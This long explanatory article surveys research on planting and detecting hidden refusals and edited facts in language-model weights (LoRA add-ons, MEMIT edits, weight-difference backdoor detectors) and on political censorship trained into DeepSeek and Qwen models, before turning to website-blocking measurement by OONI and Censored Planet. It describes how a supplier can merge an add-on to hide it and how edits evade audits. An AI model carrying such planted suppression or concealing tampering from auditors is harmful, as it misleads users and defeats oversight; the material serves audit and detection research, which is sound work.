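The two methods differ more in what an owner can check. An owner who receives the add-on as a separate file can remove it and ask the same question again, which gives an almost perfect control. A supplier can prevent this by adding BA to W before releasing the model. An owner who has the original W can still subtract it from the released weights and find that the difference has rank at most 32, whereas full fine-tuning usually leaves a difference of much higher rank.

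Direct editing changes a single fact, which researchers describe as a subject, a relation and an object. For Orvel, these could be "the dam", "failed because of" and "neglect". Common methods treat a weight matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. The activations k at the last token of the subject serve as the key, and the output Wk helps the model produce the object. The editor finds an output m that would make the model say "rain", and then makes a small change Δ so that

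(W + Δ)k ≈ m

while outputs for other keys stay nearly the same. This is soft suppression, because the model answers but gives the official cause. It would not hide the rest of the story, since the engineers' warnings and the withdrawn inquiry are separate facts that would need their own edits.

Model edits often fail when a question is worded differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* After editing with one of them, MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the planted answer to 98.2% of direct questions in one dataset, and still gave it 69.4% of the time when "not" was added to the question. Such a model might complete "the Orvel dam did not fail because of" with "rain". In another dataset this happened only 6.2% of the time, so the failure is less universal than they suggest. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the planted answer 93.4% of the time, but when asked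 whether the planted statement was true, it said yes only 37.3% of the time. An auditor could look for such contradictions, using unedited facts as a control.

Learned refusals carry over better to new wording, as Al Mamun and colleagues found with test questions that were not in the training data. But they generated both sets of questions with a language model, and most of the questions probably named the target. A question that refers to Orvel without naming it, such as one about "the worst dam disaster of 2011", might still get an answer.

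Later training weakens both planted refusals and edited facts. Al Mamun and colleagues further trained a poisoned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples about cricket, and some refusals remained after 150 passes through the data. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested edited facts in 254 configurations. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared before and after further training. The starting figures for refusals come from the main test, and the later training differed between the two studies.

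| Planted change | Before | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals about the Democratic Party, Llama 2 7B | 93% | 26% |
| Refusals about men, Llama 2 7B | 88% | 27% |
| Refusals to gamers, Llama 2 7B | 90% | 19% |
| Refusals to lawyers, Llama 2 7B | 91% | 20% |
| 1,000 facts edited with AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% (LoRA), 24.4% (full) |
| 1,000 facts edited with MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% (LoRA), 98.7% (full) |

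The results for GPT-J show that full fine-tuning does not reliably remove edits. But *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lost edited facts while their original knowledge stayed fairly stable. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore weaken a planted restriction by accident, but cannot rely on this to remove it.

### What a weight change can reveal

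Researchers have tested most weight-based detectors on trigger phrases, so the evidence for topic refusals is indirect. The closest test comes from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into directions, ordered by size:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_original = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here σᵢ is the size of the i-th part of the change, and uᵢ is the direction in which that part writes to the residual stream. For each of two matrices per layer, the software keeps the 20 directions with the largest σᵢ and records their cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary conversations. If the similarity with one direction normally stays between −0.1 and 0.2 but reaches 0.5 on a question about Orvel, the software flags the question.

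They tried this on three models that other researchers had trained to forget or withhold certain material. The software flagged 91% of the exchanges about Harry Potter in one model, 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% of those about dangerous biology and hacking in the third. It flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations. These conversations had to exclude the suppressed topics, because otherwise the software would have treated the unusual activations as normal.

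An auditor searching for an unknown topic can look at which conversations align most strongly with each direction, but the sample must include the topic. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model describe what the most extreme ones had in common. Six descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned politics, and none did for OLMo 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how Qwen handles political text, but not that Qwen suppresses any of it. Finding no such direction also proves little, because OLMo's fine-tuning data did contain political material.

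*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a way to check a fine-tuned model without running it on any text. A script lists the tokens that the weight change affects most, and a language model compares this list with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The planted behaviour was a backdoor that made generated code contact the wrong web address. After full fine-tuning, the language model flagged 40 of 47 tampered models and 7 of 320 clean ones, but it flagged none of 48 tampered LoRA add-ons. It flagged 41 of those 48 when the token list was replaced with the differences between the original and altered models' predictions on six example tasks. A planted refusal might be harder to spot in a token list, because it would make words like "sorry" more likely, as ordinary safety training also does.

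*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with add-ons. One of its measures is the share of a weight change that lies in its largest direction, σ₁/Σσᵢ. A change with sizes 6, 1 and 1 in its three directions scores 0.75, while one with sizes 3, 3 and 2 scores 0.375. Poisoned add-ons tended to be more concentrated. A classifier that used 20 such measurements correctly sorted all 100 test add-ons for each of three models. But it had learned from 100 poisoned examples of the same kind, all with simple triggers, and the attackers did not try to evade it. Bulut's reviewer had no poisoned examples to learn from, which may explain much of the difference. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly in one test group, using only the size of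 the weight changes.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) includes refusals of harmless requests, but a trigger phrase sets them off. The method compares the activations of the clean and altered models, not their weights.

Direct edits can be traced even without the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 600 edited matrices to identify the planted object. It did so correctly for 99% of new edits to GPT2-XL and 91% of those to Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing the largest components of an edited matrix restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases for GPT2-XL but only 63% for Qwen. For Orvel, the tracing method might recover the word "rain", but an auditor would still have to work out which question it answered.

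## DeepSeek and Qwen: political censorship trained into released models

Researchers planted the refusals described so far to test whether it could be done. Chinese developers have released models that avoid political topics, and Chinese law gives them a reason to make models avoid these topics. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, publish the weights of many of their models, so researchers can study this behaviour by examining the models' internals.

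### The questions a model must refuse

Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this involved submitting 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the company's model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

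The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, and the refusal test must cover 17 of them. Eight of the 17 are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism or pornography. The other nine are forms of discrimination. Developers build three banks of questions and update them at least once a month.

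| Question bank | Minimum size | Subjects | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to refuse | 500 | At least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | At least 20 each on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs | At most 5% refused |
| General content test | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |

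Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the first two banks. With 300 from each, a model may answer at most 15 of the forbidden questions and refuse at most 15 of the permitted ones. According to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, some agencies now specialise in coaching chatbots for these tests.

A model that declined every question about Chinese history would fail the standard, because it has to answer many such questions without harming the national image. This gives developers a reason to train approved answers as well as refusals, although the standard does not tell them to write propaganda.

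The rules also give developers a reason to put the restrictions in the weights. The content test applies to the model's raw output, so a filter placed after the model would not help it pass. If the developer then publishes the weights, users in other countries get the same restrictions. Services must tell users about their limitations in general terms, but the required disclosures do not include the test questions or blocked keywords.

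The thresholds appear in an appendix of reference methods. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard.

### What DeepSeek left out of its answers

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive prompts, sent through the company's API in February and March 2025. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed. Each prompt, written in Mandarin, asked the model to comment on a "social issue in China". The 20 control topics were unrelated to China and included the September 11 attacks, the 2023 Maui wildfires and internet censorship in Iran.

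R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the interface returned both. The researchers counted how many words from the topic appeared in each and calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

Suppose the topic is "Orvel dam collapse" and the reasoning contains all three words. An answer that contains only "dam" scores 33, and an answer about the nation's progress in engineering scores 0.

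Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. The interface rejected four with the error "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank for eight. Another 72 topics (about 11%) produced answers with a relevance score of 0, although the reasoning had mentioned the topic. Neither happened with any control topic. Both kinds of suppression were most common for legal institutions, politics and history, and absent for technology and rural issues. An audit that counted only missing answers would have found 12 cases and missed 72.

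The score is a crude measure, because an answer can score 0 when it discusses an event in other words and 100 when it repeats the event's name but gives the official narrative.

To find out what R1 had dropped, the researchers gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based. They treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given and compared the wording of the two answers. For topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not R1's 52 times, and "fact" did so 58 times. "Oversight" was rarer in R1's answer on 18 topics and more common on 5, while "media" was rarer on 25 and more common on 6.

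On broad social topics, R1 also used some words more often than V3 did. R1's answer used "innovation" more in 49 comparisons and less in 17, and "enhance" more in 55 and less in 23. The researchers see this as a trace of propaganda because both words are among the 500 most frequent in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. This is weak evidence, since both are also common in ordinary writing about society and the economy.

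A more serious weakness of the comparison with V3 is that V3 received the reasoning as its whole prompt, with no question attached, and may have responded to it as a draft to assess. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which are common in feedback, so some of them may never have belonged in an answer. The word lists cover only the sensitive topics, so they do not show whether the same words are also missing from answers about the Maui wildfires.

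The researchers also compared the full texts, using word counts weighted by how distinctive each word is. R1's answers on COVID-19, social rights and the environment differed from V3's significantly more than its answers on the control topics did. But they give the weight of a word as

log(2 / (1 + number of answers that contain it))

The printed formula gives log(2/2) = 0 for a word that appears in only one of the two answers, so every word that R1 left out completely would get zero weight. The researchers may have used standard software with a slightly different formula. The count of 72 off-topic answers does not depend on this calculation or on V3.

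Comparing a model's reasoning with its answers works only if the model produces reasoning and that reasoning is less censored than the answer. About a quarter of the history topics triggered suppression, yet R1's answers on history closely matched V3's. The researchers suggest that the reasoning had already moved away from the question.

### Thought suppression

DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it put their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. In thought suppression, the model writes no reasoning between them. Cyberey and Evans found that the first token after the opening marker shows whether the model will reason. A single line break normally leads to reasoning, while a double line break ends it.

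They tested three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, using 1,455 prompts that other researchers expected the Communist Party to find objectionable. For comparison, they used 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones.

| Model size | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
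| 1.5 billion | Harmless | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 7 billion | Sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 7 billion | Harmless | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 32 billion | Sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |
| 32 billion | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 32 billion | Harmless | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The largest model skipped its reasoning in 95% of its refusals of sensitive prompts, but in only 10% of its refusals of harmful requests, such as a request for malware. This suggests that the models learned political refusals and safety refusals in different ways.

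The models skipped their reasoning but still answered on 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, depending on the model, and these answers often gave the Chinese government's position. The prompts they refused often concerned historical events or criticism of leaders, while the ones they answered tended to challenge China's claims to sovereignty.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a distilled model based on Llama. The sample was 300 responses from an automated search for refused topics, half refusals and half answers. The model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but 40% of the responses with skipped reasoning were not refusals (a precision of 0.60). That precision is not much better than the 0.50 that would come from labelling every response a refusal.

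The model skipped its reasoning in 144 of the 150 refusals and 96 of the 150 answers. Some of those 96 answers were harmless and only a few sentences long. Others were longer and followed the party's position, which is soft suppression even though the model did not refuse. An auditor can use empty reasoning to choose which answers to read, but it does not show what is wrong with them.

Rager and colleagues then tested whether skipping the reasoning causes refusals. They chose 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered and forced it to leave its reasoning empty. It refused only three, so empty reasoning is not enough to cause a refusal. More likely, sensitive topics trigger both the empty reasoning and the refusal, because the model has memorised responses that it can give without reasoning.

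The test does not establish whether empty reasoning contributes to refusals on sensitive topics. Rager and colleagues give an example in which the model refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but describes them when the researchers start its reasoning with "I know that". This suggests that empty reasoning contributes, but those words do more than restart the reasoning, because they also imply that the model has something to tell.

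Rager and colleagues nevertheless argue from a second measurement that empty reasoning pushes the model towards refusal. They subtracted the model's score for "Okay" as the first word of the answer from its score for "Sorry". The difference was 3.43 times as large with empty reasoning as with normal reasoning. This shows a push towards refusal only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" in both cases. A change from −2 to −6.86 would give the same ratio but make "Sorry" less likely. Negative differences are plausible here because the model answered nearly all of these questions. The three refusals in 100 are clearer evidence than this ratio.

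Thought suppression can also return after a developer has trained it away. Perplexity released a version of this model with the political censorship removed, but empty reasoning and refusals came back when the weights were compressed to 8 bits each.

### Why a perfect probe proves little

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Greg Frank, March 2026) examines how nine open models represent political topics. The models have 3.8 to 9.4 billion parameters. Eight come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenBMB, and one, Phi-4-mini, is from Microsoft.

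Frank wrote 24 prompts about Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, the party and its leader Xi Jinping, Hong Kong and COVID-19, and paired each with a similar prompt on a topic that is not sensitive in China. At each layer tested, Frank trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines its verdict. The weights are

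w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the activations for one prompt, y holds the correct labels, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small.

The probes labelled every prompt correctly, in all nine models and at every layer tested. This is weak evidence that the models have a special detector for politically sensitive content, because the probes Frank trained to separate food from technology, science from history and geography from music also reached 100%. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, so that "sensitive" no longer meant anything, the probes for Qwen3-8B still reached 100% from the third layer onwards.

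A probe could separate Frank's 48 prompts however they were labelled, because Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. On a flat sheet, a straight line can split any three points into any two groups, provided that the points do not all lie on one line, and each extra dimension allows one more point. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence of censorship, or even of a general concept of political sensitivity.

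A better test is to train the probe on five topics and see whether it detects the sixth. In the eight models with published results, average accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 100% for three models. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time when Frank tested them on new prompts, no better than guessing. The models seem to represent something that questions about Tiananmen and Tibet have in common.

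The exact figures are less certain, because Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Over a fixed range of middle and later layers, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% for Zhipu's GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. Two of the six topics also had only one sensitive prompt each.

Phi-4-mini scores 99.0% at its best layer, higher than DeepSeek, although Microsoft had no obvious reason to train it to follow Chinese censorship rules. Even success on held-out topics shows only that a model recognises a kind of subject. Any model that had read about Orvel could probably distinguish questions about it from questions about other dams, whether or not anyone had trained it to hide what happened there.

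### Removing the political direction

Frank also checked what the models said after ablation (removing the political direction) ended their refusals. In three models (GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini), human readers classified 32 answers without ablation and 32 with it.

| Type of answer | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% |
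| Evasive in the party's favour | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Made up or too vague to identify the event | 15.6% | 12.5% |

Frank concludes that removing the direction produces accurate answers in three of the four models tested. But accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and one of the three models is Microsoft's. The results are better evidence that the edit did little damage, since none of the 32 answers from the edited models described the wrong event.

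The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false accounts of history. It substituted Pearl Harbor for the Tiananmen protests and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao briefly invited criticism of the party. Only one of its 96 answers was accurate, while 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 14% went off topic and 19% were incoherent.

According to Frank, the political direction in Qwen3-8B also carries facts about the events, so removing it also removes those facts. When Frank removed the direction for safety refusals instead, the model never described the wrong event.

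The strength of the edit may also have played a part. Frank's formula is

h′ = h − α(h·v̂)v̂

where v̂ is the political direction with length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the direction exactly, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. If the activations extend 3 units along v̂, α = 1 leaves 0, whereas α = 8 leaves −21. That is a strong push in the opposite direction, and it could confuse a model even if the direction contained no facts. The result for the safety direction counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because the size of the push also depends on how far the activations originally extended along each direction.

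The results also depend on which prompts are used to compute the direction. A direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero, but one computed from eight topics reduced refusals across all of them only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Qwen3-8B's direction had little effect in GLM-4, where refusals fell from 5 to 4 out of 48. An auditor would have to compute a new direction for each model, and perhaps for each topic.

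### From refusal to slanted answers

Frank also compared three generations of Qwen on 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
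| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose from 6.2% of the questions in the oldest model to 25% in Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero as slant reached its maximum. Frank describes the fall as a shift from refusing to answering in an approved way, but it could be chance. If Qwen3-8B and one of the newer models were equally likely to refuse, all four refusals would come from Qwen3-8B about 5% of the time. Gemini also classified two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as resembling refusals.

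The evidence for the overall level of slant is more convincing than the evidence for the trend. All four models answered most of the questions, and their answers were heavily slanted, but they gave neutral answers to matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University. Neither Qwen3.5 model refused any questions, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found no problem with them.

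Gemini is an unreliable judge of fine distinctions. In a separate set of 96 answers, it classified 43 as evasive in the party's favour, and a human reader agreed with only 14 of those classifications. No one checked the slant ratings against human judgements, so the perfect scores for Qwen3.5 depend entirely on Gemini's ratings.

The evidence is better for some older models, because two people read 128 answers in Chinese. The first found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from DeepSeek-R1-7B, compared with 9% for Phi-4-mini and none for GLM-4. The second reader largely agreed about which answers contained propaganda.

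A larger and more recent test had similar results. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics that the German company Aleph Alpha published in September 2026. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused, so slanted answers have not replaced refusals everywhere.

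The rule that models must answer most permitted questions about China's history and political system may encourage slanted answers. The dates are weak evidence for this. The standard took effect three months before Alibaba released Qwen3.5, but it is based on a technical document from February 2024, which is older than all four Qwen models.

Models can also pick up a political slant from training data that nobody chose for that purpose. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* study which found that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence what models say about China. Researchers found that even the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

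However, training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GLM-4 is also Chinese, yet 88% of its answers in Chinese were accurate. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 has the same architecture but received extra training in reasoning, and its average slant was 3.75, compared with 1.08 for GLM-4. This suggests that what a developer does after pre-training makes a large difference, though it does not show that Zhipu intended the slant.

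### Detect, route, generate

Frank explains these results in three stages. The model first detects that a question concerns a sensitive subject. It then routes the question to a kind of response learned in training, which may be a direct answer, a refusal or an approved narrative. Finally, it generates text of that kind. On this account, censorship leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model uses it. A model trained to attribute the Orvel collapse to rain could still contain information about the engineers' warnings.

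GLM-Z1 gave accurate, detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused some questions on the same topics in Chinese. The model clearly had the information, so the language of the question must have affected whether it answered. Probes showed that Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, detected political questions, but it refused none of them in English and only about 6% in Chinese.

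Frank presents the account as a description of behaviour and has not located a routing mechanism. Other internal arrangements could produce the same results. Qwen3-8B fits the account poorly, because if detection, knowledge and routing were separate, removing the political direction should not have made the model substitute Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. The account also does not cover facts that a model never learned because someone removed them from its training data.

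Many of the results come from only a few prompts, and Frank's own tests show how misleading that can be. In a survey of 46 models, Frank measured how much more often each one censored questions about China than matched questions about Western countries. When the number of questions of each kind increased from eight to 32, the gap fell from 88 percentage points to 9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 75 to −3 for a version of DeepSeek-V3, and from 61 to 0 for MiniMax. For Baidu's ERNIE, it rose from −50 to 74.

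Of the 38 models with usable results, only four had a gap above 20 points in the larger test: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, Meituan's model and, surprisingly, Amazon's Nova. For 29 models, including all the leading Western ones, the gap was no more than 10 points in either direction. One changed answer moves a model's rate by 12.5 points when there are eight questions, and by more than 6 points with the 16 questions behind the Qwen trend.

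## OONI and Censored Planet: detecting blocked websites

Unlike Frank, researchers who study blocked websites can draw on billions of tests, but they still struggle to tell deliberate blocking from ordinary faults. They can request the same page from inside and outside a censored network and compare the results, which gives them an advantage over chatbot auditors.

Two projects detect blocked websites on a large scale. OONI (Open Observatory of Network Interference) is a nonprofit whose volunteers test websites from their own connections. Censored Planet, which has a team at the University of Michigan, tests networks remotely.

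### How a network blocks a site

A browser takes up to four steps to open a page. It looks up the site's numerical address (its IP address) in the Domain Name System (DNS), then opens a TCP connection to that address. If the site uses encryption, the browser sets it up with a TLS handshake. Finally, it sends an HTTP request for the page. The internet provider carries this traffic and can interfere at any step.

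The provider usually runs the resolver, the server that answers address lookups, and can configure it to return a wrong address or to report that the site does not exist. In a few countries, equipment on the network detects lookups and sends a forged answer that arrives before the real one.

A provider can also discard all traffic to a site's IP address, but this cuts off every other site at the same address. According to OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship*, Spain has intermittently blocked parts of the web in this way while trying to stop football streams.

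Encryption hides the page but usually not the site's name, which the browser sends in readable form in its first TLS message, the ClientHello. Filtering equipment can read the name and send a forged reset, which makes the browser drop the connection, or it can discard the traffic until the connection times out. On an unencrypted connection, the provider can replace the page with a notice that the site is blocked, called a block page, which often cites a law.

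Only the block page shows users that the site is restricted. The other methods produce error messages that a crashed server or a bad connection could also cause. OONI reports that block pages have become less common as more sites use encryption, while interference with TLS has grown. Some governments slow a site down, which is the nearest equivalent of soft suppression because the site still works, but badly.

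### OONI's web connectivity test

OONI's *Web Connectivity* describes the test that its app, OONI Probe, runs on a volunteer's phone or computer. The app identifies the volunteer's DNS resolver, then looks up the site's address, connects to it, performs a TLS handshake if the site is encrypted, and requests the page. A control server on an uncensored network makes the same attempt, and OONI compares the results.

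| Step | What a censor can do | Innocent cause of a similar result | OONI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | Return a false address or report that the site does not exist | A large site directs each visitor to a nearby server | DNS anomaly, or confirmed if the address is a known sign of censorship |
| TCP connection | Discard traffic to the site's address | An unstable connection or an unreliable server | TCP/IP anomaly |
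| TLS handshake | Reset the connection or stop responding after the site's name appears | A network fault | HTTP-failure anomaly |
| HTTP request | Substitute a block page | The site shows different pages in different countries | HTTP-diff anomaly, or confirmed if the block page is known |

The app reports an HTTP-diff anomaly if the two responses have different status codes (the numbers that indicate success or an error). It also reports one if the pages differ in length by more than a set percentage, in header names, and in title. Requiring all three differences reduces false alarms from pages that change slightly between visits. *Make the blocking detection heuristics more strict* (Filastò, 2016) changed the length factor in OONI's code from 0.8 to 0.7 for the same reason.

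An anomaly means something went wrong on the volunteer's network but not at the control. OONI confirms a block only if the volunteer receives a known block page or an address that OONI associates with censorship. People review these fingerprints before OONI adds them to its database. A test can also fail outright, usually because of a software bug or a broken site, though censorship can cause this too.

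A volunteer's DNS resolver can affect the result by applying another country's censorship or bypassing censorship in their own. In one test from Australia, OONI recorded a confirmed block of the BBC because the volunteer was using a Russian resolver. An earlier study of Myanmar concluded that providers used false DNS answers in some cases and IP address blocking in others. *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues, 2023) found that the providers were using both at once. Some volunteers had avoided the false answers by using Google's or Cloudflare's resolvers, but the providers then blocked their connections by IP address.

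### From raw result to verdict

On 13 February 2023, a volunteer in Pakistan tested the website of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The resolver returned a correct address, 104.106.114.198, and the app connected to it. The app then sent its ClientHello, which contained the site's name, and the connection was reset immediately, before any of the page arrived.

OONI labelled the result an HTTP-failure anomaly. The address and the connection had both worked, and the failure came just after the site's name crossed the network, so equipment that filters by name is a likely explanation. A fault could also cause a single reset, but repeated failures at the same point in other tests on the same network would make the case for blocking much stronger.

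A test of Instagram in Iran on 19 March 2023 was easier to judge. The resolver returned 10.10.34.35, a private address that hosts the Iranian block page and could not belong to Instagram. The address was already in OONI's database, so OONI confirmed the block from a single test.

The label therefore depends on how a provider blocks a site as well as on how strong the evidence is. Even a thousand identical resets would still be labelled anomalies. In remote tests reported in *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai), resets made up 66% or 96% of the apparent censorship of TLS connections, depending on the type of server. Counting only confirmed blocks would miss most interference of this kind.

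OONI has begun to replace its single anomaly label with three scores, for "blocked", "down" and "ok", at each step of the connection. *Measuring Internet Censorship* describes this as a probabilistic metric, but OONI's *User guide* warns that people chose the scores by hand and that nobody has checked them against known cases. A score of 0.9 for "blocked" means that the rule's author considered the evidence strong, not that 90% of such cases are blocks. Any DNS answer that matches nothing from the control scores 0.75, although large sites often produce such answers without being blocked.

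OONI's *Ontology* describes the labels that OONI plans to show the public. OONI will label some anomalies "consistent with blocking" and others "not working, cause unclear" or "not working, no sign of blocking". If there are too few tests, it will use "not enough data" rather than report a block with low confidence, because "readers keep labels and discard qualifiers".

### The Telegram blocks of November 2026

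OONI has collected more than 3 billion measurements from 30,000 networks in 245 countries and territories since 2012. Its coverage is uneven because it depends on who runs its app, where and when, as two recent blocks of Telegram show.

Iraq and Jordan announced blocks on Telegram on 16 November 2026. *OONI measurements of the Telegram blocks in Iraq and Jordan* (2026) and its Chinese edition, *伊拉克與約旦的 Telegram 封鎖與 OONI 量測* (2026), compare the announcements with volunteers' tests. Iraqi volunteers had been submitting 67 to 80 Telegram tests a day, with almost no anomalies. On 16 November, 33 of 72 tests were anomalous, and from the next day all of them were, across 12 networks. WhatsApp and Signal tests in Iraq stayed at their usual levels that week, so a general network fault is unlikely to explain the anomalies.

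Before the block, OONI recorded only 1 to 8 tests a day in Jordan. On 15 November, the day before the announcement, 7 of 13 tests were anomalous. But OONI counts days in Coordinated Universal Time, and the last three hours of 15 November in that time zone fell on 16 November in Jordan. The daily counts therefore cannot show whether the block began before the government announced it.

OONI's Telegram test can report anomalies but not confirmed blocks, because OONI uses the "confirmed" label only for websites. Even a Telegram block that a government has publicly announced therefore appears in the data as an anomaly.

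### How Censored Planet tests without volunteers

Censored Planet uses servers that already exist inside a country. Suppose a government has ordered providers to block a website about the Orvel dam. Hyperquack, one of the project's tools, selects an ordinary web server in that country that is unrelated to the dam. It first requests a harmless site that the server does not host and records the error page the server returns. It then requests the Orvel site from the same server.

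The server does not host that site either, so it should return the same error. If the connection is reset or a block page arrives instead, something on the path has probably reacted to the name. Hyperquack can also put the name in a TLS handshake to test for filtering of encrypted sites.

These requests enter the country from outside, so they can miss equipment that inspects only outgoing traffic, such as residents' requests. A related tool, Quack, sends the forbidden name to echo servers, which return whatever they receive, so the name crosses the network in both directions.

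Two other tools test the earlier steps of a visit. Satellite queries DNS resolvers around the world for a site's address and compares their answers with those of trusted resolvers. Augur tests for address blocking by tracking a counter in the packets that some machines send, which can reveal whether those machines are exchanging traffic with a site.

Censored Planet says in its documentation that it has collected more than 60 billion data points since August 2018. Each week it tests about 2,000 websites from more than 95,000 vantage points, in over 200 countries altogether. It can test regularly in places where OONI has few volunteers, but its vantage points are servers, whose connections may be filtered differently from home connections.

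Sundara Raman and colleagues used the project's data to track the blocking of Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, during the Belarusian internet shutdown of August 2020. On one large network, attempts to reach Psiphon's website timed out at first, then began to end in connection resets several weeks later, after the shutdown had ended. Recording only that the site was blocked would have missed this change of method.

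Censored Planet does not count a failed test as censorship if its control test, which requests harmless content, failed too. This mattered on 9 August, the first day of the same shutdown, when the number of tests that failed to connect rose about a hundredfold and control failures rose about tenfold. Without the controls, the increase could have looked like a sudden wave of website blocking.

### False positives

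Raw anomaly counts are a poor guide to which countries censor most. Riedler and colleagues examined OONI data from September 2024 to February 2025 and found France and Brazil among the three countries with the most anomalies, while Kazakhstan ranked 25th. This is probably partly because countries with more volunteers produce more tests, but many anomalies are also not caused by censorship.

Server outages and unstable connections are the simplest cause. If a site is down for everyone, the control fails too, but a brief fault may affect only the volunteer. Repeating the test helps with these random failures. If a working site fails in 5% of attempts, and the failures are independent, all three attempts in a set of three will fail about once in 8,000 sets.

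Repeating the comparison does not help when the same innocent difference appears every time. For example, the dating service Match sends British visitors to a separate site with a different address, certificate and content, so a comparison between Britain and the United States would always find a mismatch at every step.

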